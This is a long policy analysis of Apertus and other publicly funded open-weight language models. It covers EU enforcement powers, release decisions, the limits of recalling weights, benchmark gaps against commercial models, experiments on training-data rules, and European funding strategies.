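The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order the developer to comply or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is always more than the €13.5 million that the Dutch government gave GPT-NL.

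The Commission can ask less of Apertus's provider, because the open-source exemption probably leaves only the requirements for a copyright policy and a public summary of training data. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026), a partnership of EPFL and ETH Zurich, wrote the summary and lists itself as the provider. In *Apertus v1.5* (2026), the Irish research group AIAL gave the summary a C for transparency, mainly because the section on crawled data was almost empty. If the Commission looked into Apertus, it could start with that section.

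None of these powers covers whether Ticino's tool translates accurately. The Act also does not bind a Swiss canton that uses a model for its own work, so residents have to rely on Swiss law.

### Who decides to release a model?

A single serious and likely risk is in principle enough to block a release, whether the Apertus team's own testers or the outside organisations with early access find it. The head of safety and security makes a recommendation, which goes to whoever decides, along with the full review report.

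Xu and colleagues don't name who makes the release decision in their account of the review. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* lists three project leads, Imanol Schlag, Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut. They are the obvious candidates, but the decision could also lie with the two universities' management. An outsider can't tell whether anyone without a stake in the release could have stopped it, or whether the decision-makers can overrule a recommendation not to release.

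The standard for blocking a release is also open to question. The team tested the models in Serbian because many people in Switzerland speak it. In that language, the models failed to correct harmful health advice and sometimes accepted a false suggestion that a private person had been sued. The team let the release go ahead because the models did better overall than other common open-weight models. This reasoning has some merit, since holding back Apertus wouldn't remove the worse models. But if every developer reasons this way, none has to do better than the weakest model in use. The reasoning also suits a public model poorly, because a town hall may offer it to people who would never have downloaded Llama.

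The public could not examine the reasoning when the model was released. The weights came out on 24 July 2026, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), and the technical report with the safety results followed in October. For more than two months, organisations had to decide whether to use the model without seeing those results. A developer that has finished its review before the release could publish a summary of it on the same day.

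### What cannot be undone

A company that finds a dangerous fault in a hosted model can switch the model off or add a filter the same day. A developer that has released weights can delete them from its own page, but not from anyone else's computer, and a recall by the Commission would not remove those copies either. A later version may refuse more requests or contain less personal data, but people who want the old behaviour can keep using the old weights. The developer's lack of control is also an advantage, because no company can withdraw the model from Ticino or change it without the canton's agreement.

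The Apertus team has three tools left after release, and none of them gives it control over copies.

The acceptable-use policy lists what people may not do with the model. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes such policies from rules about the model's own behaviour, which developers enforce through training or filters. A company that hosts its model can enforce both, for example by closing an abuser's account. The Swiss universities have no accounts to close, and the policy may not bind people who get the weights second-hand. Lawyers at a company that uses the model can still consult the policy to see what the developer considers misuse, and it gives the universities some legal grounds against an abuser they can identify.

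The download page requires people to accept the policy and share their e-mail address and username, so the team can notify them of updates. This probably works well for a canton or a company, but not for people who get the model elsewhere. A third party has uploaded the first 8B model as *Apertus 8B 2509 ungated*, objecting that the original download conditions violate privacy. The maker of a text-only conversion, *Apertus 1.5 8B*, kept the same conditions and approves every request automatically, but its users register with the converter, not the Swiss team. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, told Swissinfo that he knows of at least 70 deployments and more than 100 derivative versions. Hugging Face counts over four million downloads. Many of those are surely repeats or abandoned experiments, but the team evidently doesn't know where most copies are.

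The third tool is an address for requests to remove personal data or copyrighted text. For version 1.0, the universities promised to regularly publish a file of hash values that users could apply as an output filter. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text. Software can hash the names in the model's output, compare them with the file and delete any matches, so the file doesn't have to list the names in readable form. The method misses alternative spellings, and anyone who guesses a name can hash it to check whether that person is on the list.

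For version 1.5, the team has replaced this promise with a weaker one. The model card, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, states that there is currently no output filter. The team will try to update its training data filters and release new weights at least twice a year, and it strongly advises users to switch to the new weights every six months. Someone whose home address is in the training data could wait half a year for a new version, which might still reproduce the address if the team trains it from the old weights, as it did with version 1.5. The schedule is ambitious, since more than ten months passed between the first two versions, but it is easy to check because the next release is due by late January 2027.

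### What would better governance add?

In Swisscom's (2025) launch announcement, Joshua Tan of Public AI called Apertus proof that AI can be public infrastructure "like highways, water, or electricity". People who depend on a water company can complain to it, and a regulator can make it respond. Public AI developers so far offer much less recourse.

An independent board could decide on releases, or at least publish its own view of them. It would need access to the confidential review and members who don't work for the developers or the funder. Staff of the defence ministry, which supplied two of the outside testers, would probably not qualify. Neither Apertus nor any comparable public project appears to have such a board. Ai2 has a board of directors, but that board is responsible for the institute's success and so isn't independent.

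Published incident reports would matter more for Apertus than for a commercial chatbot. OpenAI can check its own records when something goes wrong, but Ticino runs its tool in a closed data centre to keep outsiders from seeing the documents, so the Apertus team will learn of a harmful mistranslation only if the canton reports it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a reporting system for harms that appear after release, similar to those for medicines. A public developer could start with a form for hosts to report problems and a public list of confirmed faults, with the affected versions and a workaround for each.

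The team is willing to disclose problems. Xu and colleagues describe how their software, while collecting images from the web, kept contacting addresses on security blacklists. Internet providers then blacklisted an address that the supercomputer's other users shared. The team stopped collecting and built a better filter with the computing centre's security staff. However, they disclosed this in a long technical report, not in an incident log, where a host would look.

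A complaints procedure needs a named body, a deadline and a way to appeal. Apertus has an e-mail address and a contact page, and its model card directs removal requests to the dataset owners or the team. It is also unclear which organisation a complaint should be about. The EU summary lists the Swiss National AI Institute as the provider, while the project's home page, Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, lists the initiative as the developer and two university AI centres as the copyright holders.

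Freedom-of-information law is the one area where public developers have a clear lead over companies. EPFL and ETH Zurich are subject to the Swiss act, so a journalist can request the release recommendation, although the universities may withhold parts of it on security grounds. Charles University, which coordinates OpenEuroLLM, has similar duties under Czech law, and the Dutch ministry that pays for GPT-NL has them under Dutch law. The corporate partners in these projects have no such duties. Ai2 is private, so American law gives the public access only to what the government holds about its grants, and Singapore has no freedom-of-information law.

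Secure funding is rarer. The EU's grant for OpenEuroLLM covers three years, but people may use its models for much longer. A grant from CSCS supported Apertus 1.5, and EPFL says the team plans regular updates over the coming years, but a plan does not guarantee funding. Lavrovsky acknowledged to Swissinfo that there is some debate over how much public computing time the project uses. GPT-NL may have more secure funding, because its licence fees give TNO an income for maintenance, provided enough customers sign up.

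### How do commercial laboratories compare?

An audit checks whether the developer followed its own rules and whether its published claims are true. Laws have so far required less auditing than safety testing, which checks, for example, whether a model can help build a weapon.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to have independent outside evaluators assess models with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they search and find no qualified evaluator. They also agree to deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. It requires the largest developers to disclose the extent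 to which they involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't require an audit. Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that included annual third-party audits.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily agreed to give the US government's AI safety institute access to major new models before and after release. The Apertus team's arrangement is similar but goes further in one way, because its testers received versions of the model with the refusals removed. It is also voluntary, so the team can drop it for the next release.

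The legal duties depend on compute, a measure that suits frontier companies. A public developer below the compute thresholds has no duty to report incidents under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, even though it can't recall its weights once they are released. The Apertus team voluntarily published a Code of Practice document covering transparency and copyright. It could also voluntarily adopt the incident-reporting deadlines in the Code's safety chapter.

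### Can a research consortium keep this up?

One objection is that universities are bad at supporting a model after its release. Xu and colleagues list 23 people in the core team. Universities employ many of their researchers on fixed-term contracts and reward them for papers, so the person who understands a faulty filter may have left by the time somebody reports it. Users who complained about long conversations with the first models had to wait for the next version to get better weights.

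The objection holds for research groups but is much weaker for the institutions around them. CSCS, which runs a national supercomputer, has permanent staff who noticed the blacklisted traffic and helped fix the problem. SURF, one of the three organisations behind GPT-NL, already runs a round-the-clock incident response team for Dutch universities. These teams handle network attacks and would have to learn to assess a faulty model, but they know how to take reports and warn the people affected.

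With open weights, the developer also has less to do in an emergency, because only the host can switch off a faulty service. Hosts such as Ticino's computer centre and Swisscom therefore need someone on call at night. The developer needs a few permanent staff who can reproduce a fault, warn registered users and prepare a corrected version. Employing them would cost little compared with a training run of millions of processor hours, and a funder could make it a condition of the grant.

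## How much capability do these commitments cost?

Apertus does worse on most tests than the best open-weight models of the same date, including some less than half its size. People often attribute this gap to its commitments to openness, lawful data and wide language coverage, which may explain part of it. Apart from these commitments, public developers have less money, fewer staff and less experience than Alibaba or Google.

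### How large is the gap?

Xu and colleagues ran Apertus 1.5 and its competitors on the same tests, with thinking mode off for every model. The table gives some results for the larger models, in per cent. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 exam questions in subjects from law to physics, most with ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems. Global-MMLU has exam questions in many languages, and SwitzerlandQA asks about Switzerland.

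| Model | Release | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | Global-MMLU | SwitzerlandQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Fully open | 56.4 | 64.0 | 66.5 | 69.8 |
| EuroLLM 22B | Fully open | 49.1 | 43.2 | 58.2 | 66.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Fully open | 66.0 | 79.6 | 65.0 | 61.4 |
| K2-V2 70B | Fully open | 73.3 | 85.8 | 77.7 | 71.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | Open-weight | 56.4 | 50.4 | 69.6 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 71.1 | 75.0 | 77.7 | 74.2 |
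| Qwen3.5 27B | Open-weight | 81.9 | 89.6 | 83.0 | 74.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open-weight | 84.8 | 96.4 | 84.7 | 77.8 |

Apertus is 25.5 points behind Qwen and 28.4 behind Gemma on MMLU-Pro, and at least as far behind in mathematics. The gaps are smaller on the multilingual tests, at 16.5 and 18.2 points on Global-MMLU and 4.5 and 8.0 on SwitzerlandQA.

Xu and colleagues make a stronger claim for the 8B model. They write that it trails Qwen3.5 9B by 13 points on English knowledge tests but by only two or three on multilingual and cultural ones. The 13-point gap comes from a single English test, MMLU, and the gap on MMLU-Pro is 27 points. Across the 12 multilingual and cultural tests in their table, the median gap is about two or three points, but the average is about six. On Global-MMLU, the multilingual counterpart of MMLU, Qwen leads by 15 points, slightly more than in English. Apertus seems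 to handle many languages about as well as Qwen does, but it has less knowledge, whichever language the question is in.

The comparison includes no closed commercial model. For a rough idea of the gap, Google reported in February 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The larger Apertus model scored 32.1% on a test that Xu and colleagues label only "GPQA". That test may use a different selection of the questions, and Google's model was allowed to reason first, so subtracting one score from the other wouldn't give a reliable measure of the gap. Still, 32.1% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and turning on thinking mode didn't clearly help, since two runs gave 30.1% and 37.3%.

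Openness alone can't explain these gaps, because fully open models differ so much. K2-V2 has as many parameters as Apertus and is released with its data, code and checkpoints, yet it scores 16.9 points higher on MMLU-Pro and beats Llama 3.3, whose data is secret. Nvidia's Nemotron, which Xu and colleagues class as open-weight, only ties with Apertus. K2-V2's results are odd, though, because it gets 88.1% on MMLU but only 31.1% on IFEval, a test of following simple instructions on which Apertus gets 87.8%. It may reason at length even with thinking off, which would help in exams but break rules about format. OLMo's results don't show this pattern, and it scores 9.6 points higher than Apertus on MMLU-Pro with less than half the parameters.

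However, a developer can publish all its data without removing old pages from sites that later opted out. The comparison shows that a fully open model can perform much better than Apertus, but it doesn't rule out that Apertus's stricter data rules reduce capability.

### Training without opted-out sites

The best way to measure how much capability a data rule takes away is to train two models that differ only in whether the rule was applied. Fan and colleagues did this with models of 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They trained the first on the full collection and the second on the collection without the sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which removed 8% of the tokens. For a third, they also removed every site on a list of 1,158 news publishers, about another 4%.

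On ten tests of general knowledge and language understanding, the three models averaged 42.5%, 42.8% and 42.6%. The second model's lead over the first comes from one test, WinoGrande, where it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. Without that test, the first model leads by 0.3 points. Neither difference means much, so respecting opt-outs did not measurably reduce general knowledge.

The models trained without the opted-out sites were, however, worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to mislead a language model. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and medical sites, which often block crawlers, supply much of the structured material, and that newspapers help models reject the false statements.

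A more serious limitation is that such small models have little knowledge to lose. All three scored about 20% on CommonsenseQA, where random guessing would score 20%, and 32% on MMLU, where it would score 25%. Models this close to chance would score about the same with or without the missing pages.

In a second experiment, the researchers took a model that had already seen 1.6 trillion tokens without the opted-out sites. They trained it on another 100 billion, adding back the largest opted-out sites from one field at a time. These are the results on tests related to each field, in per cent:

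| Sites added back | Tokens in the collection | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 1 billion | Reuters-QA | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| News | 1 billion | Facts that change over time | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| Medicine | 10 billion | PubMedQA | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Medicine | 10 billion | Health and science claims | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| Mathematics and science | 1.4 billion | SciQ | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that medicine, the only field in which both tests improved, shows a noticeable gap, but the evidence is suggestive at best. PubMedQA's test set has 500 questions, so a 1.6-point difference is eight answers, and in a shorter version of the experiment the score fell by 0.4 points. The medical sites also contain seven to ten times as much text as the other groups, so the amount of text could explain the result just as well as the subject. The science test mostly requires recall, and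 the researchers say their models were too small to test scientific reasoning reliably.

They also warn that larger models memorise more and might therefore lose more. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison at 8 or 70 billion parameters. Apertus can't provide it, because no second version was trained with the excluded pages.

The capability loss may also have grown since January 2025, because heavily used sites and reputable news sites are more likely to opt out. In measurements collected in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that contributed most to three training collections had restrictive rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of sites. Another survey found that 60.0% of reputable news sites block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer that honours opt-outs may therefore lose more and more good sources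 while keeping bad ones.

### Training on openly licensed text only

A rule that admits only public-domain and openly licensed text is much stricter. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) tested it in two ways. The first was to train identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on the paper's own collection beat those trained on three other openly licensed collections on every test.

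The more important comparison is with FineWeb, which includes web pages regardless of licence. The model trained on FineWeb did better on most tests. The model trained on openly licensed text did better on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, but significantly worse on three tests of everyday common sense, with questions such as how to get a stain out of a carpet. Kandpal and colleagues suspect that their collection lacks relevant text, and note that it contains few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sports. Open licences are common on research papers and government documents, so openly licensed training data includes many patents but few personal accounts of everyday tasks such as fixing a bicycle.

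They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The first beat earlier models of the same size and token budget, such as Llama 1, on more than half of the tests, and led by a wide margin in programming. The second was competitive with Llama 2 and an early OLMo model.

These results show that openly licensed text is enough to train a useful model, but they don't rule out a loss of capability from using only that text. The comparison models date from 2023 and 2024, and Comma benefited from training methods that have become common since Llama 1, such as averaging several late checkpoints. Those methods may have made up for some of the capability lost by restricting the data. Kandpal and colleagues also included the more recent Qwen3 8B for reference. Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, and it did better than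 Comma on most tests.

The rule also limits how much text is available. To reach two trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues went through their training mixture about twice, repeating some sources up to 16 times. They expect a better mixture would have produced a better model, but no mixture would have provided 36 trillion different tokens. The shortage is worse outside English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents the largest openly licensed collection of German text, with about 155 billion tokens from 41 sources. That is about a hundredth of what the first Apertus models used.

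Nobody seems to have repeated the Comma experiment at a larger size. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes TinyComma, a smaller model with 1.8 billion parameters. It did best among open models of its size on the tests used but scored below Comma. GPT-NL is much larger and also has strict data rules, but TNO has not trained a matching model on unrestricted data for comparison.

People who work with Apertus also believe that its data rules reduce its performance. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that doing without some data has consequences for performance, and Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy said that it can lead to a slight quality gap. "Slight" describes the results of the controlled experiments fairly well, but a 25-point deficit on MMLU-Pro is too large to call slight.

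### Computing time

The Apertus team stopped training its 70B version 1.5 model at about 2 trillion tokens, half of what it had planned, to free processors for its next pretraining project. This is the most concrete evidence of a shortage of resources. Xu and colleagues give the shortened run as one of two reasons for the 70B model's weak results with images and audio, where it barely improves on the 8B model. They say that these abilities were still improving as training went on, so the model missed much of the gain when training stopped early.

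They don't attribute the text scores to the cut. The model had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in version 1.0, so the missing 2 trillion were only about a tenth of the planned total. A good part of those 2 trillion would also have been images and audio, with their captions and transcripts, which made up about 45% of the tokens the model did get before its context extension.

Too little compute in the main training run also doesn't seem to explain Apertus's weaker results in English and mathematics. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, Apertus 1.5 70B took about 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Ai2 trained OLMo 3 32B on roughly 6 trillion tokens, which works out to 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about a sixth as much. MBZUAI trained K2-V2 on about 12 trillion tokens, or 5.0 × 10²⁴ operations. Both models do better than Apertus in those two areas. Qwen3.5 27B's token count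 is not public, but the previous generation's 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 36 trillion tokens, would have needed 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations, almost the same as Apertus.

Compute is a more plausible cause in the smaller model's case. Apertus 1.5 8B was trained on about 19 trillion tokens, including images and audio, just over half as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3 8B.

A larger budget also pays for more experiments before the main run, and the lack of them probably hurt Apertus. The second reason for the 70B model's weak image and audio results is that the team had probably set the learning rate too low in version 1.0. In tests for version 1.5, twice the rate worked better. The team had also tried doubling the rate for the 8B model because that worked better in small experiments, but the benefit didn't carry over to the full run, and the change contributed to the team's decision to start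 again. A company with more processors could have tested such settings at several sizes first.

The effects of staff and experience are hard to separate from those of computing time. A larger team might have caught the faulty settings earlier, but Ai2's model does better than Apertus even though Ai2 is also tiny compared with Alibaba. No available evidence shows how much staff and experience matter.

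### Many languages

About 40% of the training data for the first Apertus models was in languages other than English, compared with around 10% for current AI models in general, according to estimates cited by Swissinfo. A model with a fixed number of parameters that also learns Romansh, Tamil and Swahili may have less capacity left for English. Alexis Conneau and colleagues found such an effect in 2020 in models much smaller than Apertus. Adding languages at first helped languages with little training text, but beyond a certain point it made the model worse across languages. Making the model larger reduced the problem.

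Apertus was trained on 9 trillion tokens of English text (60% of its 15 trillion total), which is more than OLMo 3 32B was trained on in all. Any loss in English capability from multilingual training must therefore come from the model's limited capacity, not from a shortage of English text. Nobody has trained an English-only Apertus to measure that loss.

The benefits are easier to see. Xu and colleagues tested translation from German into Rumantsch Grischun, the standard written form of Romansh, scoring the output against a reference translation on a scale up to 100. The small Apertus 1.5 model scored 65.7, while Gemma 4 31B, nearly four times its size, scored 49.3. Results were similar for the regional varieties of Romansh. The gains do not hold in every language. For Serbian in Cyrillic script, the small model's score fell from 54.9 in version 1.0 to 8.2 in version 1.5, possibly because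 it now answers in the Latin alphabet.

### Post-training

Xu and colleagues also tested the base models, and the results help to locate the gap. These are the MMLU-Pro scores before and after post-training, in per cent:

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 43.8 | 56.4 | +12.6 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 36.8 | 49.1 | +12.3 |
| OLMo 3 32B (after: version 3.1) | 48.0 | 66.0 | +18.0 |
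| K2-V2 70B | 45.4 | 73.3 | +27.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 78.0 | 81.9 | +3.9 |

Before post-training, Apertus was 1.6 points behind K2-V2 and 4.2 behind OLMo. On one mathematics test it scored higher than K2-V2, by 32.7% to 28.9%. Nearly all of K2-V2's lead and more than half of OLMo's therefore appeared during post-training. Some of the change comes from the testing method, because base models and chat models need different prompts. Nemotron's score fell from 67.2% to 56.4%, most likely because its developers designed it to reason before answering and the test didn't allow it to.

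The gap is wider with thinking mode on. Apertus 1.5 70B solves 21.7% of the problems from the 2025 AIME competition, while the thinking versions of OLMo 3.1 and K2 solve 78.8% and 74.6%, respectively. Ai2 and MBZUAI also publish their data, so full openness doesn't prevent a model from learning competition mathematics.

Further post-training might still improve the Apertus models. Preference tuning raised the larger model's MMLU-Pro score from 44.4% to 56.9% after reinforcement learning had slightly lowered it. The charter stage changed the smaller model's average score over 37 tests by only 0.2 points.

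Post-training doesn't explain Qwen's lead. Qwen3.5 was already 34 points ahead of Apertus as a base model, and post-training narrowed the difference to 25.5.

### Learning from stronger models

Qwen's early lead probably comes partly from training on text that other models wrote. In its 2025 report on Qwen3, Alibaba said it had used its earlier models to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code for pretraining. It also trained its smaller models to imitate its largest ones. A base model built this way has been trained on exam questions long before post-training starts. Alibaba hasn't published the data, so nobody outside the company can tell how many points this adds.

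A public developer can also train its models on the output of stronger ones, as the Apertus team does. The team had four models (Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and MiniMax M2.7) write out step-by-step reasoning for mathematics and instruction-following problems. It also had an early version of the 8B model try each problem eight times, and the final training data included reasoning only for the problems that model failed every time.

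In a controlled comparison at 8 billion parameters, training on reasoning written by larger models raised scores on mathematics tests by 7 to 18 points with thinking mode on. It also lowered scores on instruction-following tests by 12 to 14 points, mostly because about a quarter of the model's reasoning got stuck in repetition and never reached an answer.

This comparison allows a rough estimate of how much capability a model would lose under a stricter rule. Apertus was trained partly on text written by language models, which nobody can trace to its sources. If the Apertus team had excluded that text, as Kandpal and colleagues did, it would have lost the worked reasoning and the mathematics points that came with it. It would also have lost the preference data, in which Qwen models wrote most of the better answers. Reinforcement learning might have made up for part of this, but nobody has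 tested how much.

The team gave up some capability for safety in one documented case. Adding a small amount of instruction data at the end of pretraining improved mathematics, programming and instruction following. Repeating that data five times improved the scores further but made the model less safe, because it had learned the few examples of refusals too closely, so the team kept the smaller amount. Xu and colleagues don't say how many points the team gave up.

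### How far behind in time?

Federico Magnolfi, head of language processing at Artificialy, told Swissinfo that Apertus 1.0 was around two years behind the best US models when it launched. This is a practitioner's estimate rather than a measurement, but his company builds products on Apertus, so it has little reason to exaggerate the gap.

Test scores allow a rough comparison with models of the same size. Apertus 1.5 8B scores 48.8% on MMLU-Pro and 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 48.4% and 47.6% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which came out exactly two years earlier, in July 2024. The Apertus model is well ahead in following instructions and somewhat behind on school mathematics. The larger Apertus model trails Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, by 14.7 points on MMLU-Pro, so on that test it was more than 19 months behind an open-weight model of equal size. The best commercial models of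 2024 were already stronger than these Llama models.

Open-weight models in general are closer to the frontier. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that they lagged behind the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. More recently, physicists at CERN tested models as assistants for running the CMS particle detector. *Archi* (2026) reports that the best Qwen model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.3, which was about four months old, but trailed GPT-5.5. This is only one application, and the assistant could search the experiment's documents, which probably helps weaker models keep up.

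A lag in months is easier to grasp than a score, but it depends heavily on the test. Apertus isn't behind at all on the Romansh translation scores, while two years may underestimate its lag in competition mathematics. Releasing weights can't explain the lag behind the best open-weight models, since the companies that make those models release their weights too.

### Which costs are established?

Controlled experiments have tested only the data rules, and only on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. At that size, honouring opt-outs does not measurably reduce general knowledge but may slightly reduce medical knowledge, while using only openly licensed text somewhat reduces everyday knowledge. Weaker post-training probably explains most of Apertus's deficit to K2-V2 and a good part of its deficit to OLMo, and the shortened run probably hurt its abilities with images and audio. It is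 unknown how much covering 1,000 languages or having a small staff reduces capability.

How much capability larger models lose when developers honor opt-outs is also unknown, but measuring it would take relatively little compute. Training two 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each would take about 10²³ operations, or 1.4% of the compute used to train Apertus 1.5 70B. One of the two would have to be trained on pages whose owners had opted out, so the team would need a legal basis for the experiment and should not release that model.

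## Should public developers try to match commercial systems?

A public developer could spend its next grant on catching up with the best commercial systems, or accept being behind and pay for something companies don't offer. Politicians, researchers and the developers disagree about which is the better use of public money.

### Five strategies

The most ambitious strategy is to build a public frontier laboratory to work on the most capable AI systems. Supporters call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics centre near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, estimates that the laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Its main argument is that making advanced AI reliable is an unsolved scientific problem, and that existing European programmes lack the computing power to work on it. The EU spends at most €400 million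 on computing for each AI Factory, which gives start-ups and researchers access to supercomputers. That would buy about 5,000 top Nvidia processors, while companies were already building clusters of more than 100,000. The think tank also wants the laboratory to guard its model weights, so outsiders could check much less of its work than they can of Apertus.

The EU's frontier plans are smaller. EuroHPC JU (2026), which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, launched a competition for a model "designed to outperform state-of-the-art systems" on a range of tasks, and the EUROPA consortium won. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen says this shows that Europe "can match the best while staying true to our values" (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, 2026). The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a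 year, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. Under the rules summarised by Cineca, an Italian supercomputing centre, universities could join a bid but a private company had to lead it.

On 2 December 2026, seven European countries announced a non-profit laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes its field as "beyond large language models". Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* gives the example of a model that predicts how a physical scene will change after an action. EFAI would therefore try to develop the next kind of AI instead of catching up with today's chatbots. Its founders promise open science but haven't settled the licences for its models.

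Scientists disagree about whether Europe needs a new institution. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a viewpoint on the research-policy site Science|Business, dismisses the current plans as far too small and calls for one pan-European research centre. Kimmo Koski, who heads the Finnish computing centre CSC, argued in Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) that the EU should make the most of EuroHPC instead of "reinventing the wheel". CSC hosts one of EuroHPC's largest machines, so he has a stake in the answer.

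The Apertus team wants to train a fully open base model that others can adapt. Imanol Schlag told EPFL that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The best argument for this strategy is that few institutions can afford to train a large model from scratch, but many can continue its training, fine-tune it or train a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). The project isn't entirely consistent about its ambitions, because the Swiss AI Initiative still advertises Apertus as competitive with top open models of the same size. Apertus's results in mathematics and general knowledge contradict that claim.

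A public developer could also specialise in languages and public services that companies neglect, as the GPT-NL team does for Dutch. Companies earn little from a language like Romansh, so public money can make a large difference. Xu and colleagues collected blind ratings from bilingual people of translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh. The small Apertus 1.5 model averaged 77.1 out of 100, EuroLLM 22B averaged 3.5, and a small model from the French company Mistral averaged 0. The raters came from the team and its professional contacts, but the difference is too large for that to explain.

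Specialising takes deliberate work on each language. Apertus did so well in Sursilvan because the team had trained it specifically on Romansh varieties. It scored only 34.2 in Bernese German, and its 73.8 in Dutch was below EuroLLM's 85.0.

AI Singapore mostly adapts commercial open-weight models. This lets it benefit from Alibaba's huge training runs for the price of some post-training. The economic model by Qiu and colleagues helps to compare this strategy with adapting a fully open base. If the original developer takes no share of the revenue, the model's performance after adaptation is:

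α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − cω)/2

Here α₀ is performance before adaptation, ω is openness on a scale from 0 to 1, and c is the running cost relative to revenue. If c is 0.1, adaptation adds 0.45 to the performance of a fully open model and about 0.28 to that of a model with an openness of 0.6. The less open model still performs better after adaptation if it started more than 0.17 ahead. The units are arbitrary, so the formula can't be used to choose between Qwen and Apertus. It also leaves out the value of knowing what the training data contained, which was AI Singapore's reason for adapting Apertus as well.

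Finally, governments could leave model-building to others and pay for computing access and independent evaluation. Anyone could then use the computing power, and evaluators could test the models people use, whoever made them. Supporters tend to argue for parts of this strategy. Kapoor (2026), in *Europe’s AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure*, wants publicly funded computing to be available to researchers and smaller firms. Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026) covers *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), a proposal to spend €100 billion on tripling Europe's share of the world's computing capacity, from 5% to 15%, and to bring frontier AI expertise into EU institutions. The proposal's contributors include the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager and the economist Philippe Aghion, but it notes that contributors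 don't necessarily endorse all of it.

### Who uses public models?

Apertus has been downloaded four million times, but its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knows of about 70 outside deployments, so downloads are a poor measure of use. The true number of deployments is probably higher, because an organisation can run the model in its own data centre without telling anyone. Neither number measures how many people rely on the results. Lavrovsky told Swissinfo that it is still an open question how far the model's potential is turning into actual use.

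Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, runs Apertus to prepare local political news. Its journalists also use an Apertus-based tool to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Researchers at EPFL used Apertus as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a framework for building medical models. AI Singapore chose Apertus because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data a model was trained on, Leslie Teo told Swissinfo.

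These users wanted known training data or a model they could run themselves, and most of them have experts who can check the output. For example, a journalist can look up the transcript before accusing anyone of a contradiction. The evidence modestly supports the strategies of building an open base and specialising, but several of the users are close to the project, and AI Singapore is the only one from outside Switzerland.

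Liip is the clearest case of a potential customer deciding against Apertus for its clients. "We felt it wasn't ready yet," Josef Kruckenberg told Swissinfo. In one of Liip's tests, though, the chatbot gave the wrong population for Zurich partly because the search software had picked an outdated source. A public developer that wants more users may therefore have to spend money on the surrounding software as well as the model.

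There is no such evidence yet for a public frontier laboratory, since EUROPA has no finished model and EFAI has yet to open.

### What the budgets show

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, or almost $2 billion a day (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The table shows how long the four companies would take, at that rate, to spend the amount in each public plan, with euros converted at $1.10.

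| Public plan | Amount | Period | Companies' time to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NL | €13.5 million | Whole project | 11 minutes |
| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million | 3 years | 30 minutes |
| EFAI, private contributions | €800 million | 5 years | 11 hours |
| EU supercomputers and AI Factories | €10 billion | 2021–2027 | 5.5 days |
| CERN for AI (proposal) | €30–35 billion | 3 years | 17–19 days |
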